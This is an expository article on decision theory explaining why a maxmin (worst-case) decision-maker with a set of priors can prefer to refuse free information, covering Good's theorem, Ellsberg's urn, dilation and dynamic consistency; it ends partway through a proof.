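# When a worst-case decision-maker prefers not to receive free information

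## Free information, sets of priors and worst-case choice

An agent that assigns one definite probability to each possibility and picks the option with the highest average payoff never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof of this result, one of the best known in decision theory, in 1967. The result does not extend to a more cautious kind of agent. Where evidence is too weak to support any one probability, some economists and philosophers let the agent keep a set of probability distributions and judge each option by its worst average payoff over that set. Such an agent can strictly prefer to choose without free evidence, and may even give up some payoff to avoid it.

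Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, present the problem as a conflict between two attractive views, that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence and that a rational agent may lack precise probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, give the aversion to information as one reason for rejecting the cautious approach altogether. The dispute also matters in practice, because a regulator who reasons from worst cases must decide whether to commission a forecast before acting.

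### States, acts and free information

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state is one way the world might be in the relevant respects that the agent does not control, such as the colour of a marble that someone is about to draw. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Betting on black, for example, yields a win in the states where the marble is black and a loss in the others. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts meet a few coherence conditions behaves as if it had one probability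 function and one utility function and always chose the act with the highest expected utility.

A signal is a partition of the states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. Receiving the signal means learning which group contains the true state. For example, the suit of a face-down playing card divides fifty-two possible states into four groups, so learning the suit leaves thirteen states possible.

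Information is free when it costs nothing to obtain and does not itself change the payoff of any outcome. A blood test that the patient must pay for is not free information, however useful it is. Bradley and Steele also exclude two less obvious cases, a friend's offer to reveal how the novel you are reading ends and advance details of your own surprise party. Neither costs any money, but a reader who knows the ending enjoys the book less, so learning it changes the utilities. The philosopher Wheeler holds that every purported exception to the rule in favour of free information involves a hidden loss of this sort, which the agent can weigh against the benefit of a better choice once someone has identified it.

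Gathering the information must also leave the states unchanged. For example, a birdwatcher who creeps up to check whether a heron is still on the bank may frighten it off. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* treats the theorem as false unless one adds presuppositions about how learning bears on acts and states. Worst-case choosers have trouble with free information even when all these conditions hold.

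The value of information is the value of choosing after the signal minus the value of choosing without it, both judged beforehand.

### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the single fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another relative to that fact and much more about the race. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, both figures are correct, and Ayer could find nothing in that view to explain why a bettor should prefer the better-informed one. In a three-page reply, Good explained the preference by arguing that an agent that chooses on more evidence expects to do better.

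Others had reached the same idea earlier. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death, Ramsey (1990) proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation. Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

The theorem concerns an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. When the agent learns which group of states contains the true one, it discards the states outside that group and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Observing a free signal before choosing gives this agent at least as much expected utility as choosing at once, and strictly more unless a single act is best whatever the signal turns out to be.

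In the proof, p(k) is the probability of signal k, and U(a | k) is the expected utility of act a after the agent learns k.

- Choosing now is worth: max over a of Σ p(k) U(a | k)
- Choosing after the signal is worth: Σ p(k) max over a of U(a | k)

An agent that chooses now must use the same act whatever the signal, so it gets the maximum of the averages, while an agent that waits can choose an act for each signal and gets the average of the maxima. Let a\* be the act that is best now. After any signal k, a\* is still available, so the best act is worth at least U(a\* | k). The value of waiting is the average of these best values, weighted by p(k), so it is at least the value of choosing a\* now. The two are equal only if a\* is still among the best acts after every signal that has positive probability.

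Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making the agent certain of anything.

Bradley and Steele illustrate it with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to select an urn and then draws a marble from it. The agent may bet on black, which yields 3 units of utility if the marble is black and −1 if it is white, or decline and receive 0. The free signal is the name of the urn.

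| | Urn X (probability 1/2) | Urn Y (probability 1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act for each urn | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Without the signal, the agent bets and has an expected utility of 1. With it, the agent bets if the urn is X and declines if the urn is Y, which raises its expected utility to 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5. This gain is only in expectation. Half the time the agent will learn that the urn is Y, and its expected utility will fall from 1 to 0. Even then, the agent is better off knowing, since it would otherwise have made a bet that was sure to lose.

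The gain shrinks as the urns become more similar. Bradley and Steele also consider eight black and two white marbles in X, with the numbers reversed in Y. Betting is then worth 2.2 if the urn is X and −0.2 if it is Y. The agent still declines to bet on Y, so the signal raises its expected payoff from 1 to 1.1. If the split were seven to three, betting would be worth 1.8 on X and 0.2 on Y. The agent would then bet in either case, so the signal would be worth nothing, the lowest value free information can have for an expected-utility maximiser.

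### Ambiguity and the three-colour urn

In each of these cases the agent has a definite view of what is in the urns. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight argued that many decisions are not like this. He distinguished "risk", where numerical probabilities are available, from "uncertainty", where they are not. Sceptics doubted that the distinction affected behaviour, because people facing uncertainty might still act as though they had probabilities in mind. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that cannot be explained this way.

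An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other sixty are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets. (In Ellsberg's own version red is the known colour and the prize is $100; the colours and the prize of 10 here follow Al-Najjar and Weinstein.)

| Bet | Black (30 balls) | Red (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
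| On black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| On black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| On red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between a bet on black and a bet on red, and then between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow". Very often they preferred black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", each time choosing the bet with a known chance of winning (1/3 for black and 2/3 for "red or yellow").

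No single probability distribution fits this pattern. An agent that prefers the bet on black to the bet on red must hold that P(black) > P(red). If it also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", it must hold that P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(red) > P(black), which contradicts the first inequality. The size of the prize and the agent's risk aversion make no difference, because every bet has the same two possible outcomes.

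These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts pay the same amount in some state, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. The bets on black and on red both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to 10 turns them into the bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", yet people's preference reverses.

Simple pessimism about payoffs does not explain the pattern either. Each of the four bets pays 0 in some state and 10 in another, so an agent that compared only the worst payoffs, or some weighted average of the worst and best, would be indifferent among all four.

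Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. His report of how people responded when they reconsidered their choices carries more weight. Some of those he asked, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's conditions. But a number of thoughtful people still wanted to stand by their choices after he showed them the conflict with those conditions, and Savage himself was one of them when Ellsberg last asked him.

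On Ellsberg's account, these people were responding to how much information they had about the likelihoods, how reliable it was and how consistent it was. He called this quality of information ambiguity. In the urn example, the agent knows that P(black) is 1/3 but doesn't know P(red), which could be any number x between 0 and 2/3, leaving 2/3 − x for P(yellow). (Strictly, x must be a multiple of 1/90, but this doesn't affect the argument.) These distributions make up the agent's prior set, the set of distributions it treats as possible before learning anything. Ambiguity can then mean uncertainty about which probabilities are right, represented by a prior set with more than one member.

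### The maxmin rule

How should an agent with many priors choose? Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out the most widely used answer, and the journal version by Gilboa and Schmeidler followed in 1989. For a prior set C, the value of an act a is

V(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(a(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s and u is utility. The agent computes each act's expected utility under every prior in the set, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the act whose lowest figure is highest. Economists call this maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short; in philosophy and statistics it often goes by the name gamma-maximin.

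Applied to the urn, with the prize counted in units of utility, the rule gives these values:

| Bet | Expected utility when P(red) = x | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| On black | 3.33 for every x | 3.33 |
| On red | 10x | 0, at x = 0 |
| On black or yellow | 10(1 − x) | 3.33, at x = 2/3 |
| On red or yellow | 6.67 for every x | 6.67 |

So the agent prefers black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", as Ellsberg's respondents did. It judges the bet on red as if the urn held no red balls and the bet on "black or yellow" as if it held no yellow ones. No single distribution fits both assumptions. A maxmin agent can make choices that an expected-utility maximiser cannot because it can judge each bet by a different distribution.

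Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, and the two distinctive ones concern hedging. Consider a bet on red and a bet on yellow, each with a maxmin value of 0. If a fair coin decides which bet counts, the ambiguity cancels out, because the chance of winning is half of x plus half of 2/3 − x, which is 1/3 whatever the mix of the sixty balls. The combination is therefore worth 3.33. An expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent between the two bets would see no gain in the coin toss. The axiom of uncertainty aversion, which Schmeidler had introduced earlier, allows for a gain by requiring that a mixture of two equally ranked acts is never worse than either. Certainty-independence, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced, requires that mixing two acts with the same sure outcome never reverses the agent's preference between them. The standard independence axiom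 requires this for mixtures with any act, which rules out a gain from hedging.

The remaining axioms are routine requirements, such as a complete and transitive ranking. By the theorem, an agent meets all the axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed and convex set of priors. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) Unless the agent is indifferent among all acts, its preferences determine the set uniquely.

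Gilboa and Schmeidler's case for the rule is that the agent has too little information to form one prior, so it considers several, and because it dislikes the uncertainty, it looks at the lowest expected utility among them. They cite the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought a worst-case solution reasonable, in general, when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. The rule is also milder than its name suggests, because a maxmin agent is willing to take a bet it may lose if it knows the odds, and it maximises expected utility when its prior set has only one member. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, quoted by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, wrote that the Ellsberg choices "seem sensible at a normative level" as a response to imprecise information.

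Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the choices to a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, the person who offers a bet may have rigged the odds, so it makes sense to be wary. People then carry that wariness over to an urn whose contents nobody can adjust against them. They also argue that a single choice is too easy a test, because a way of choosing that seems sensible once may seem absurd when the agent has to choose, learn something and choose again.

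### Updating a set of priors

To apply the rule after a signal, the agent needs a way to revise its prior set. The most direct method is prior-by-prior updating, which Bradley and Steele call generalised conditioning: the agent conditions every member of the set on the evidence by Bayes' rule and keeps all the results. If the evidence is E, the new set is

{P(· | E) : P in C and P(E) > 0}.

Suppose the agent learns that the ball from Ellsberg's urn is not black. Under the prior with P(red) = x, the probability of red becomes x divided by 2/3, so the range of possible values widens from between 0 and 2/3 to between 0 and 1. When updating on evidence E, the agent discards only the priors that gave E zero probability. A prior that made E very unlikely stays in the set and is treated the same as one that made E almost certain.

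Bradley and Steele regard this as arguably the most natural extension of Bayes' rule to sets of priors. It lets a maxmin agent compare choosing now with choosing later. By Good's theorem, an agent that held only one prior from the set, and used it for both the earlier and the later choice, would never expect to lose by receiving free information.

But a maxmin agent values each act by its lowest expected utility across the set of priors. The prior that gives this minimum may change after the signal, and may differ from one signal to the next. Good could treat the value of an act now as the average of its values after each signal because he used the same probabilities throughout. The lowest expected utilities need not average out in this way, so his proof no longer works. This leaves open whether the theorem still holds for a maxmin agent.

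## A worked example: paying not to learn which urn was drawn

It does not hold, and Bradley and Steele show why by changing one detail of their urn problem. The coin toss and the payoffs stay the same (3 for winning a bet on black, −1 for losing it and 0 for declining), but the agent no longer knows what is in each urn. It knows only that X and Y hold ten marbles each, and that ten of the twenty are black and ten are white. Urn X may contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, and Y contains the rest.

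Let b be the share of black marbles in X, so the share in Y is 1 − b. The agent's prior set has one prior for each value of b from 0 to 1. (Strictly, b must be a multiple of 1/10, but this doesn't affect the example.) Under every prior, each urn has probability 1/2.

If the agent chooses without learning which urn the coin picked, the probability of black is b/2 + (1 − b)/2, which is 1/2 whatever b is. A bet that wins with probability q is worth 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1, so this bet is worth 1 under every prior, and the agent takes it.

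Now suppose the agent is first told that the urn is X. Under prior-by-prior updating, the probability of black changes from 1/2 to b, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected utility of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. A maxmin agent judges the bet by its lowest expected utility, −1, and declines. The agent also declines if told that the urn is Y, because the probability of black is then 1 − b, which has the same range.

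| | Probability of black | Expected utility of the bet | Lowest value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Bet |
| After "urn X" | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | −1 | Decline |
| After "urn Y" | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | −1 | Decline |

The agent can work all this out in advance. If it learns the name, it will decline and get 0 whichever urn comes up. If it does not learn the name, it will bet, and it values that bet at 1. The information is therefore worth −1, and the agent will pay any price below 1 to avoid it. When the agent knew that all the black marbles were in X, the same information was worth 0.5.

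### Dilation and the lost hedge

Statisticians call this widening of the probabilities dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as occurring when an event's range of probabilities after the signal contains its range beforehand, whichever signal arrives. The last condition makes dilation strange, because the agent knows in advance that its view will become less definite. This is true in the two-urn problem but not in Ellsberg's urn, where learning that the ball is not black widens the range for red, but learning that it is black narrows the range to 0. In a coin-tossing example in *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023), an agent starts with a precise probability for the second toss and ends up with the whole range from 0 to 1, however the first toss lands.

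Learning the urn's name does this damage because it removes a hedge. If X holds few black marbles, Y holds many, so whatever makes the bet worse on one urn makes it better on the other by the same amount. The bet is worth 4b − 1 on X and 3 − 4b on Y, and the average of the two is 1 for every b. While the urn is unknown, the agent in effect holds half of each bet and the ambiguity cancels out, just as it did when a coin toss decided between a bet on red and a bet on yellow. Once the urn is named, the agent holds only one bet, with nothing to offset it. The bet's value now depends on how many black marbles that urn contains, and the agent learns nothing about b from the name.

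The example also works with a coin instead of urns. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) builds a similar bet on a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim A is true, while the agent knows nothing about A. Jack paints over both sides of the coin, then writes whichever of "A" and "not A" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The agent may bet on the toss, winning $100 if the coin lands heads and losing $90 if it lands tails.

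Before the toss, heads has a probability of 1/2 and the bet is worth $5. Suppose the agent then sees the coin land with "A" facing up. The coin has landed heads only if A is true, so the probability of heads is now the probability of A, which could be anything between 0 and 1. If "not A" faces up, the probability of heads is the probability that A is false, which could also be anything between 0 and 1. A maxmin agent that cares only about the average amount of money would take the bet without looking but decline it after looking, so it would pay almost $5 to avoid seeing the coin.

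Doctors may face the same problem with a diagnostic test. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) models a clinician as a maxmin agent who must choose a treatment. It proves that if a test dilates the clinician's range of probabilities for illness, updating on the result never gives the clinician a higher value than ignoring it, even when the test is free. The wider range still includes every probability the clinician considered possible before, so the lowest expected utility of each treatment cannot rise.

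### Smaller amounts of ambiguity

An agent that considers every split of the marbles possible is an extreme case. Suppose instead that b lies between 1/2 − a and 1/2 + a, where a is from 0 to 1/2. Urn Y is the mirror image of X, so its share of black marbles has the same range. Without the signal, the bet is still worth exactly 1. After either signal, the lowest probability of black is 1/2 − a, so the bet's lowest value is 4(1/2 − a) − 1, or 1 − 4a. The agent therefore bets after the signal if a is below 1/4 and declines if it is above 1/4.

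To put a value on learning, the agent must also decide how to score its future choices from its current standpoint. There are two common ways to do this.

Under consistent planning, which philosophers also call sophisticated choice, the agent predicts what it will do after each signal and then judges that course of action by the priors it holds today. This is the method that Bradley and Steele use. If a is below 1/4, the agent predicts that it will bet on whichever urn comes up. Seen from today, that is the same as betting on an unknown urn, which is worth 1, so the value of information is 0. If a is above 1/4, the agent predicts that it will decline both times and get 0, so the value of information is −1. (At exactly 1/4 the agent is indifferent after the signal, and the answer depends on how it breaks the tie.)

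Under recursive evaluation, the agent takes the worst-case values that it will assign after each signal and averages them as if they were payoffs. Where the probabilities of the signals are themselves ambiguous, it uses the lowest such average. Here each signal has a probability of 1/2 under every prior. The agent's value after either signal is 1 − 4a if it still bets and 0 if it declines, so learning is worth the larger of 1 − 4a and 0. Subtracting the 1 that it can get without learning gives

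value of information = max(1 − 4a, 0) − 1 = −min(4a, 1).

| a | Black marbles in X | Lowest value of the bet after a signal | Value of information, consistent planning | Value of information, recursive evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 3 to 7 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2 to 8 | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The methods disagree when there is some ambiguity but too little to change the agent's choice. In the row where X holds between four and six black marbles, the agent bets whether or not it hears the name, and it wins or loses on the same marbles either way. Consistent planning therefore gives the signal a value of 0, but under recursive evaluation the agent would pay up to 0.4 to avoid hearing it.

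That 0.4 combines two worst cases that cannot both be true. After "urn X" the agent assumes that X has four black marbles, and after "urn Y" it assumes that Y has four, but it knows that the two urns hold ten black marbles in total. A rectangular prior set would contain every such combination, but this one does not. The argument for recursive evaluation is that the agent really will value its position at 0.6 after either signal, and that it can solve a long decision problem by working backwards from such values.

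Recursive evaluation does not always lower the value of information. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) scores an experiment similarly, by the expected utility of the worst-case choice that follows each result. For one class of prior sets, it proves that a more informative experiment is never worth less than a less informative one.

Consistent planning is also awkward, because it makes the value of information drop suddenly. The value falls from 0 to −1 when the range of black marbles widens from "three to seven" to "two to eight". Just past the threshold, the agent foresees that it will turn down a bet whose lowest value is barely negative, even though it values that bet at 1 today. But consistent planning gives the stronger evidence that maxmin agents avoid information, because the agent refuses information only when learning would change what it does. The −1 therefore needs explaining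 even if the recursive losses are an artefact of the scoring.

### Why a committee would refuse

No single prior in the set gives a reason to refuse the information. An agent who was sure of the value of b and maximised expected utility would take the bet on both urns if b were between 1/4 and 3/4, so learning which urn was drawn would be worth 0. If b were above 3/4, the agent would bet on X and decline on Y. Its expected utility from learning would be half of 4b − 1, which exceeds 1 by 2b − 3/2, a gain that rises from 0 at b = 3/4 to 0.5 at b = 1. By symmetry, the gain for b below 1/4 is 1/2 − 2b, which also reaches at most 0.5. Under every prior, then, the value of learning is between 0 and 0.5, consistent with Good's theorem, but the maxmin agent values it at −1.

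To explain this, Bradley and Steele treat the agent as a committee. Each member holds one prior from the set, all of them care equally about the payoffs, and the committee judges each option by the lowest expected utility any member assigns it. Mrs. Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White is certain that they are all in Y. The committee declines the bet if it learns which urn was drawn, because Mr. White expects to lose if the urn is X and Mrs. Black expects to lose if it is Y. If the committee learns nothing, every member values the bet at 1 and the committee takes it.

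The table gives each member's own expected utility, with a third member who believes that each urn holds five black marbles.

| | Mrs. Black | Mr. White | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, then decide alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Choose without learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learn, then let the committee decide | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mrs. Black would like to learn the name if she could then bet on X and decline on Y, and Mr. White would like to learn it if he could do the opposite. No member thinks that learning would do harm, because each imagines making the final decision, but the committee will make it instead. Once they take this into account, all the members agree that it is better not to know, and each would give up any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out.

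Bradley and Steele remark that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence instead of paying to avoid it. An agent that could hear the name and bet anyway would lose nothing by hearing it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) similarly finds that free information can be bad for a maxmin agent that cannot fall back on ignoring it. The agent in the example cannot do this, because after hearing the name it applies the maxmin rule again and declines the bet.

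### Earlier results

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, had already proved a more general result than Bradley and Steele's, though for known probabilities. Bradley and Steele do not claim to have discovered the problem. Suppose a woman prefers lottery B to lottery A. Someone will roll a die, and she will get the lottery she chooses if it shows a six and some fixed lottery otherwise. By the independence axiom, she should still choose B. Suppose she violates the axiom and would choose A without knowing the result, and someone offers to tell her whether the die shows a six before she chooses. If she accepts and it does, she will choose B, because she prefers B once the die no longer matters. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing B in advance. She would rather choose A in advance, so she turns the information down.

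Wakker showed that any violation of independence leads to a case like this, and he noted that the argument also works for unknown probabilities if the sure-thing principle replaces independence. For example, in a variant of the two-urn problem, the bet automatically stands if the urn is Y, and the agent decides only what happens if the urn is X. After hearing "urn X", it prefers to decline. Beforehand it prefers to bet, because betting on both urns is worth 1, while betting on Y alone is worth −0.5 in the worst case, when Y has no black marbles. Hearing which urn was drawn before it decides therefore leaves the agent 1.5 worse off.

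The theorem shows only that an agent who violates independence will refuse free information in some situation, not how common such situations are. Wakker presented the theorem as an argument for independence, since he thought an agent following a good theory of choice should always welcome free information. He conceded that readers might find the argument circular.

Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, use sets of priors to study a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and who then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how likely each disease is but has no idea how either relates to the address. Grünwald and Halpern proved that ignoring the address has the best worst case if the set of priors contains every possible relationship between address and disease and the payoffs depend only on the disease. Ignoring the address gives the same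 expected payoff whatever the relationship is, and no other plan can do better in the possible case where there is no relationship. The same reasoning applies to the two urns, where the prior with b = 1/2 makes the name of the urn irrelevant to the colour of the marble.

They also calculated how much updating can increase an agent's expected loss. Suppose an event has a probability of 1/3, and the agent loses 1 for predicting wrongly whether it will happen. An agent that ignores the signal predicts that the event will not happen and has an expected loss of 1/3. An agent that updates on the signal considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible. Its safest choice is to pick between the two predictions at random with equal probability, which raises its expected loss to 1/2.

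Bradley and Steele cite this paper for the claim that an agent may pay to avoid free evidence, but the theorem only identifies the best plan to make beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern credit the point about paying to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who noted that an agent choosing by the worst case after each observation would pay a small amount not to see it. In 2008 Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish published a sequential decision problem that Bradley and Steele acknowledge is similar to the two-urn bet.

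Seidenfeld saw the willingness to pay as a flaw in choosing by the worst case after each observation. Grünwald and Halpern also consider that a poor way to choose, and they prefer that an agent commit to the plan with the best worst case before it observes anything. For the two urns, that plan is to bet regardless of which urn was drawn, and it works only if the agent still bets after learning which urn it was.

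## Why it happens: plans that will not be carried out

A maxmin agent no longer bets once it hears the urn's name. It can predict this change of mind, and by refusing to hear the name it makes sure that it acts on its present preference rather than its later one.

The same change of mind can happen to anyone who chooses as Ellsberg's respondents did, whether or not they follow the maxmin rule. Their choices violate at least one of two conditions on choice over time, each of which looks reasonable by itself.

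### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after each piece of news, it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand. Consequentialism requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen, not on forgone options or past plans. (The ethical theory of the same name is unrelated.) The economist Mark Machina, whom Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote, described consequentialism as cutting a decision tree just before the current choice and keeping only what follows.

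An expected-utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule meets both conditions, so it can solve a long decision problem by starting with the last choice and working backwards. The best last choice does not depend on how the agent got there, and the agent can count on making it.

Together, the two conditions imply Savage's sure-thing principle. Take Ellsberg's urn again, with thirty black balls and sixty that are red or yellow. The agent can bet on black or red for a prize of 10, and it receives an amount c if the ball is yellow, whichever bet it made. Suppose it learns, before betting, whether the ball is yellow.

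1. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets c either way. Its possible plans therefore differ only in which bet it makes after hearing "not yellow".
2. By dynamic consistency, it ranks those plans beforehand in the same order as it will rank the two bets after hearing "not yellow". (Economists usually extend this to ties, so the agent cannot escape by becoming indifferent.)
3. By consequentialism, the later ranking does not depend on c, because the agent can no longer receive c.
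4. So the earlier ranking does not depend on c either.

The last line is the sure-thing principle applied to this urn, and the same steps work for any two acts that pay the same in some group of states. Ellsberg's respondents violated the principle, so at least one of the two conditions must fail for them.

The converse also holds. Siniscalchi (2011) proves in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* that an agent who satisfies consequentialism is dynamically consistent exactly when its initial preferences obey the sure-thing principle and its later preferences follow from them by Savage's version of Bayesian updating. He calls this a folk theorem because versions of it go back to Savage.

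The derivation treats Ellsberg's bets as plans made by an agent that expects to learn whether the ball is yellow, although Ellsberg offered them without promising any news. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, objects that an agent may expect different news or none, and that dynamic consistency should apply only to the news the agent expects. But even under Hill's version of the condition, an agent that knows it will hear "yellow" or "not yellow" cannot hold the Ellsberg preferences.

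Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that a model can have any two of these three properties, but not all of them: full freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. Some economists give up the first by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. Others give up consequentialism by letting the agent's updating depend on its original plan. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency, as does the agent with the two urns.

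### The three-colour urn with a signal

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Ellsberg's urn to show what happens to an agent of this last kind. Act u pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow, and act d pays 10 if it is red or yellow. The agent can choose between them immediately or first learn, for free, whether the ball is yellow.

As before, x is the probability of red, which lies anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The expected utilities are:

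| | Act u | Act d | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 10(1 − x), lowest 3.33 | 6.67 for every x | d |
| After "not yellow" | 10/(1 + 3x), lowest 3.33 | 30x/(1 + 3x), lowest 0 | u |
| After "yellow" | 10 | 10 | Either |

As with the two urns, the signal removes a hedge. Before the signal, d wins on all sixty red and yellow balls, however many of them are red. After "not yellow", d wins only if the ball is red, and there may be no red balls. u still wins at least a third of the time.

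The agent would abandon some plans under any updating rule that depends only on what it has learned, not just under prior-by-prior updating. Suppose it revised its beliefs in some other way and preferred the bet on red after hearing "not yellow". It would then carry out its plan in this problem but abandon its plan in the version where yellow pays 0, because there it prefers the bet on black beforehand. After "not yellow", the two versions offer identical bets on identical evidence, so the agent must prefer the same bet in both and depart from its plan in one of them.

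### Three agents

How much harm the signal does depends on what the agent knows about itself and on what it can do about it.

An agent that does not foresee the switch expects to choose d whatever the signal shows. It therefore values its position at 6.67 with or without the signal and sees no reason to refuse it. But if it learns that the ball is not yellow, it takes u. So accepting the signal actually gives it a payoff of 10 on black or yellow, which it valued at only 3.33 at the start.

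Economists call such an agent naive, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that it can lose for certain. Suppose it can have u immediately, or pay a fee of 1 to hear whether the ball is yellow and then choose between u and d. (They use an arbitrarily small fee; 1 keeps the figures simple.) Paying and then choosing d is worth 5.67 and taking u immediately is worth 3.33, so the agent pays, planning to choose d. But if it hears "not yellow", u is worth 2.33 in the worst case and d is worth −1, so it chooses u. It ends up with 9 on black or yellow and −1 on red, whereas taking u immediately would have given it 10 and 0, so it is worse off by 1 whatever the colour of the ball.

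An agent avoids this trap if it follows consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow. The idea comes from the economist Robert Strotz, who studied people whose tastes change over time. The agent foresees that accepting the signal means ending up with u, which is worth 3.33 today, while refusing lets it choose d, which is worth 6.67. The signal therefore has a value of −3.33 (exactly −10/3), and the agent will pay any amount below 3.33 to avoid it. Recursive evaluation gives the same value for accepting the signal. The agent values its position at 10 after "yellow" and at 3.33 after "not yellow", and the worst average is 3.33, reached when no ball is yellow.

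A third agent can bind itself to d, for example by signing a contract or leaving instructions with someone who will choose d for it. The signal then makes no difference, because the agent gets d either way.

| Agent | Act it ends up with after the signal | Value with the signal | Value without it | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee the switch | u, having planned d | 3.33 (it expects 6.67) | 6.67 | −3.33 (it expects 0) |
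| Foresees the switch | u | 3.33 | 6.67 | −3.33 |
| Can bind itself | d | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |

If the signal will arrive anyway, an agent that foresees the switch will pay up to 3.33, the value of commitment, to bind itself to its original plan.

### The charge of absurdity

The published version of *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) lists aversion to information among the behaviours that most economists would consider "absurd or irrational". It uses a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), who call a choice rational if the person does not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision but no new information. Some common errors fail this test. For example, people often judge an event to be less likely than one of its own special cases, but are embarrassed when someone explains why that is impossible.

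Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect the same embarrassment from someone whose Ellsberg choices lead them to refuse the signal. They suggest that a statistician who found himself choosing not to look at all of the data would feel it. The refusal is stranger because economists introduced sets of priors to describe agents that lack reliable information, and such agents should want information at least as much as anyone else. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the original choices between bets were mistakes, not that these agents should learn to put up with the signal.

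Siniscalchi accepts the test and wants to apply it earlier. He argues that theorists should study only preferences that people keep after reflection. Some people may reflect on the whole problem and still prefer d before the news and u after it. Criticizing how these people cope with the conflict is then only a complaint that the conflict exists, which they have already accepted. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have reported their own taste for dynamic consistency, which no principle of rationality obliges others to share.

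How people would react to the analysis is a factual question. The responses Ellsberg collected do not answer it, because he did not show his respondents that their choices could lead them to turn down free evidence.

### Information against commitment

Siniscalchi's main reply is that when the agent accepts the signal, it chooses with more information but also with its later preferences instead of its present ones. Refusing the signal may therefore show only that the agent wants to control the later choice. This argument does not depend on anyone's reactions.

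He compares this with attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 2 does not necessarily like risk, because the gamble also pays more on average, at 5. Someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff dislikes risk but would still take the gamble, since half the square root of 10 is about 1.58 and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. To find out whether people like risk, one must offer them options that differ only in risk. Likewise, to find out whether an agent dislikes information, one must let it bind itself to a plan both with and without the information.

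An agent that can commit to a plan in advance is never worse off for receiving free information. Let A be the set of acts available without the signal, and let V(a) be the value the agent places on act a before the signal arrives.

- A plan assigns an act from A to each signal. In every state it pays what the act assigned to that state's signal pays there, so the plan amounts to an act itself. Call the set of all such plans A\*.
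- For any act a in A, one of the plans is to choose a after every signal. This plan pays exactly what a pays, so A\* contains everything in A.
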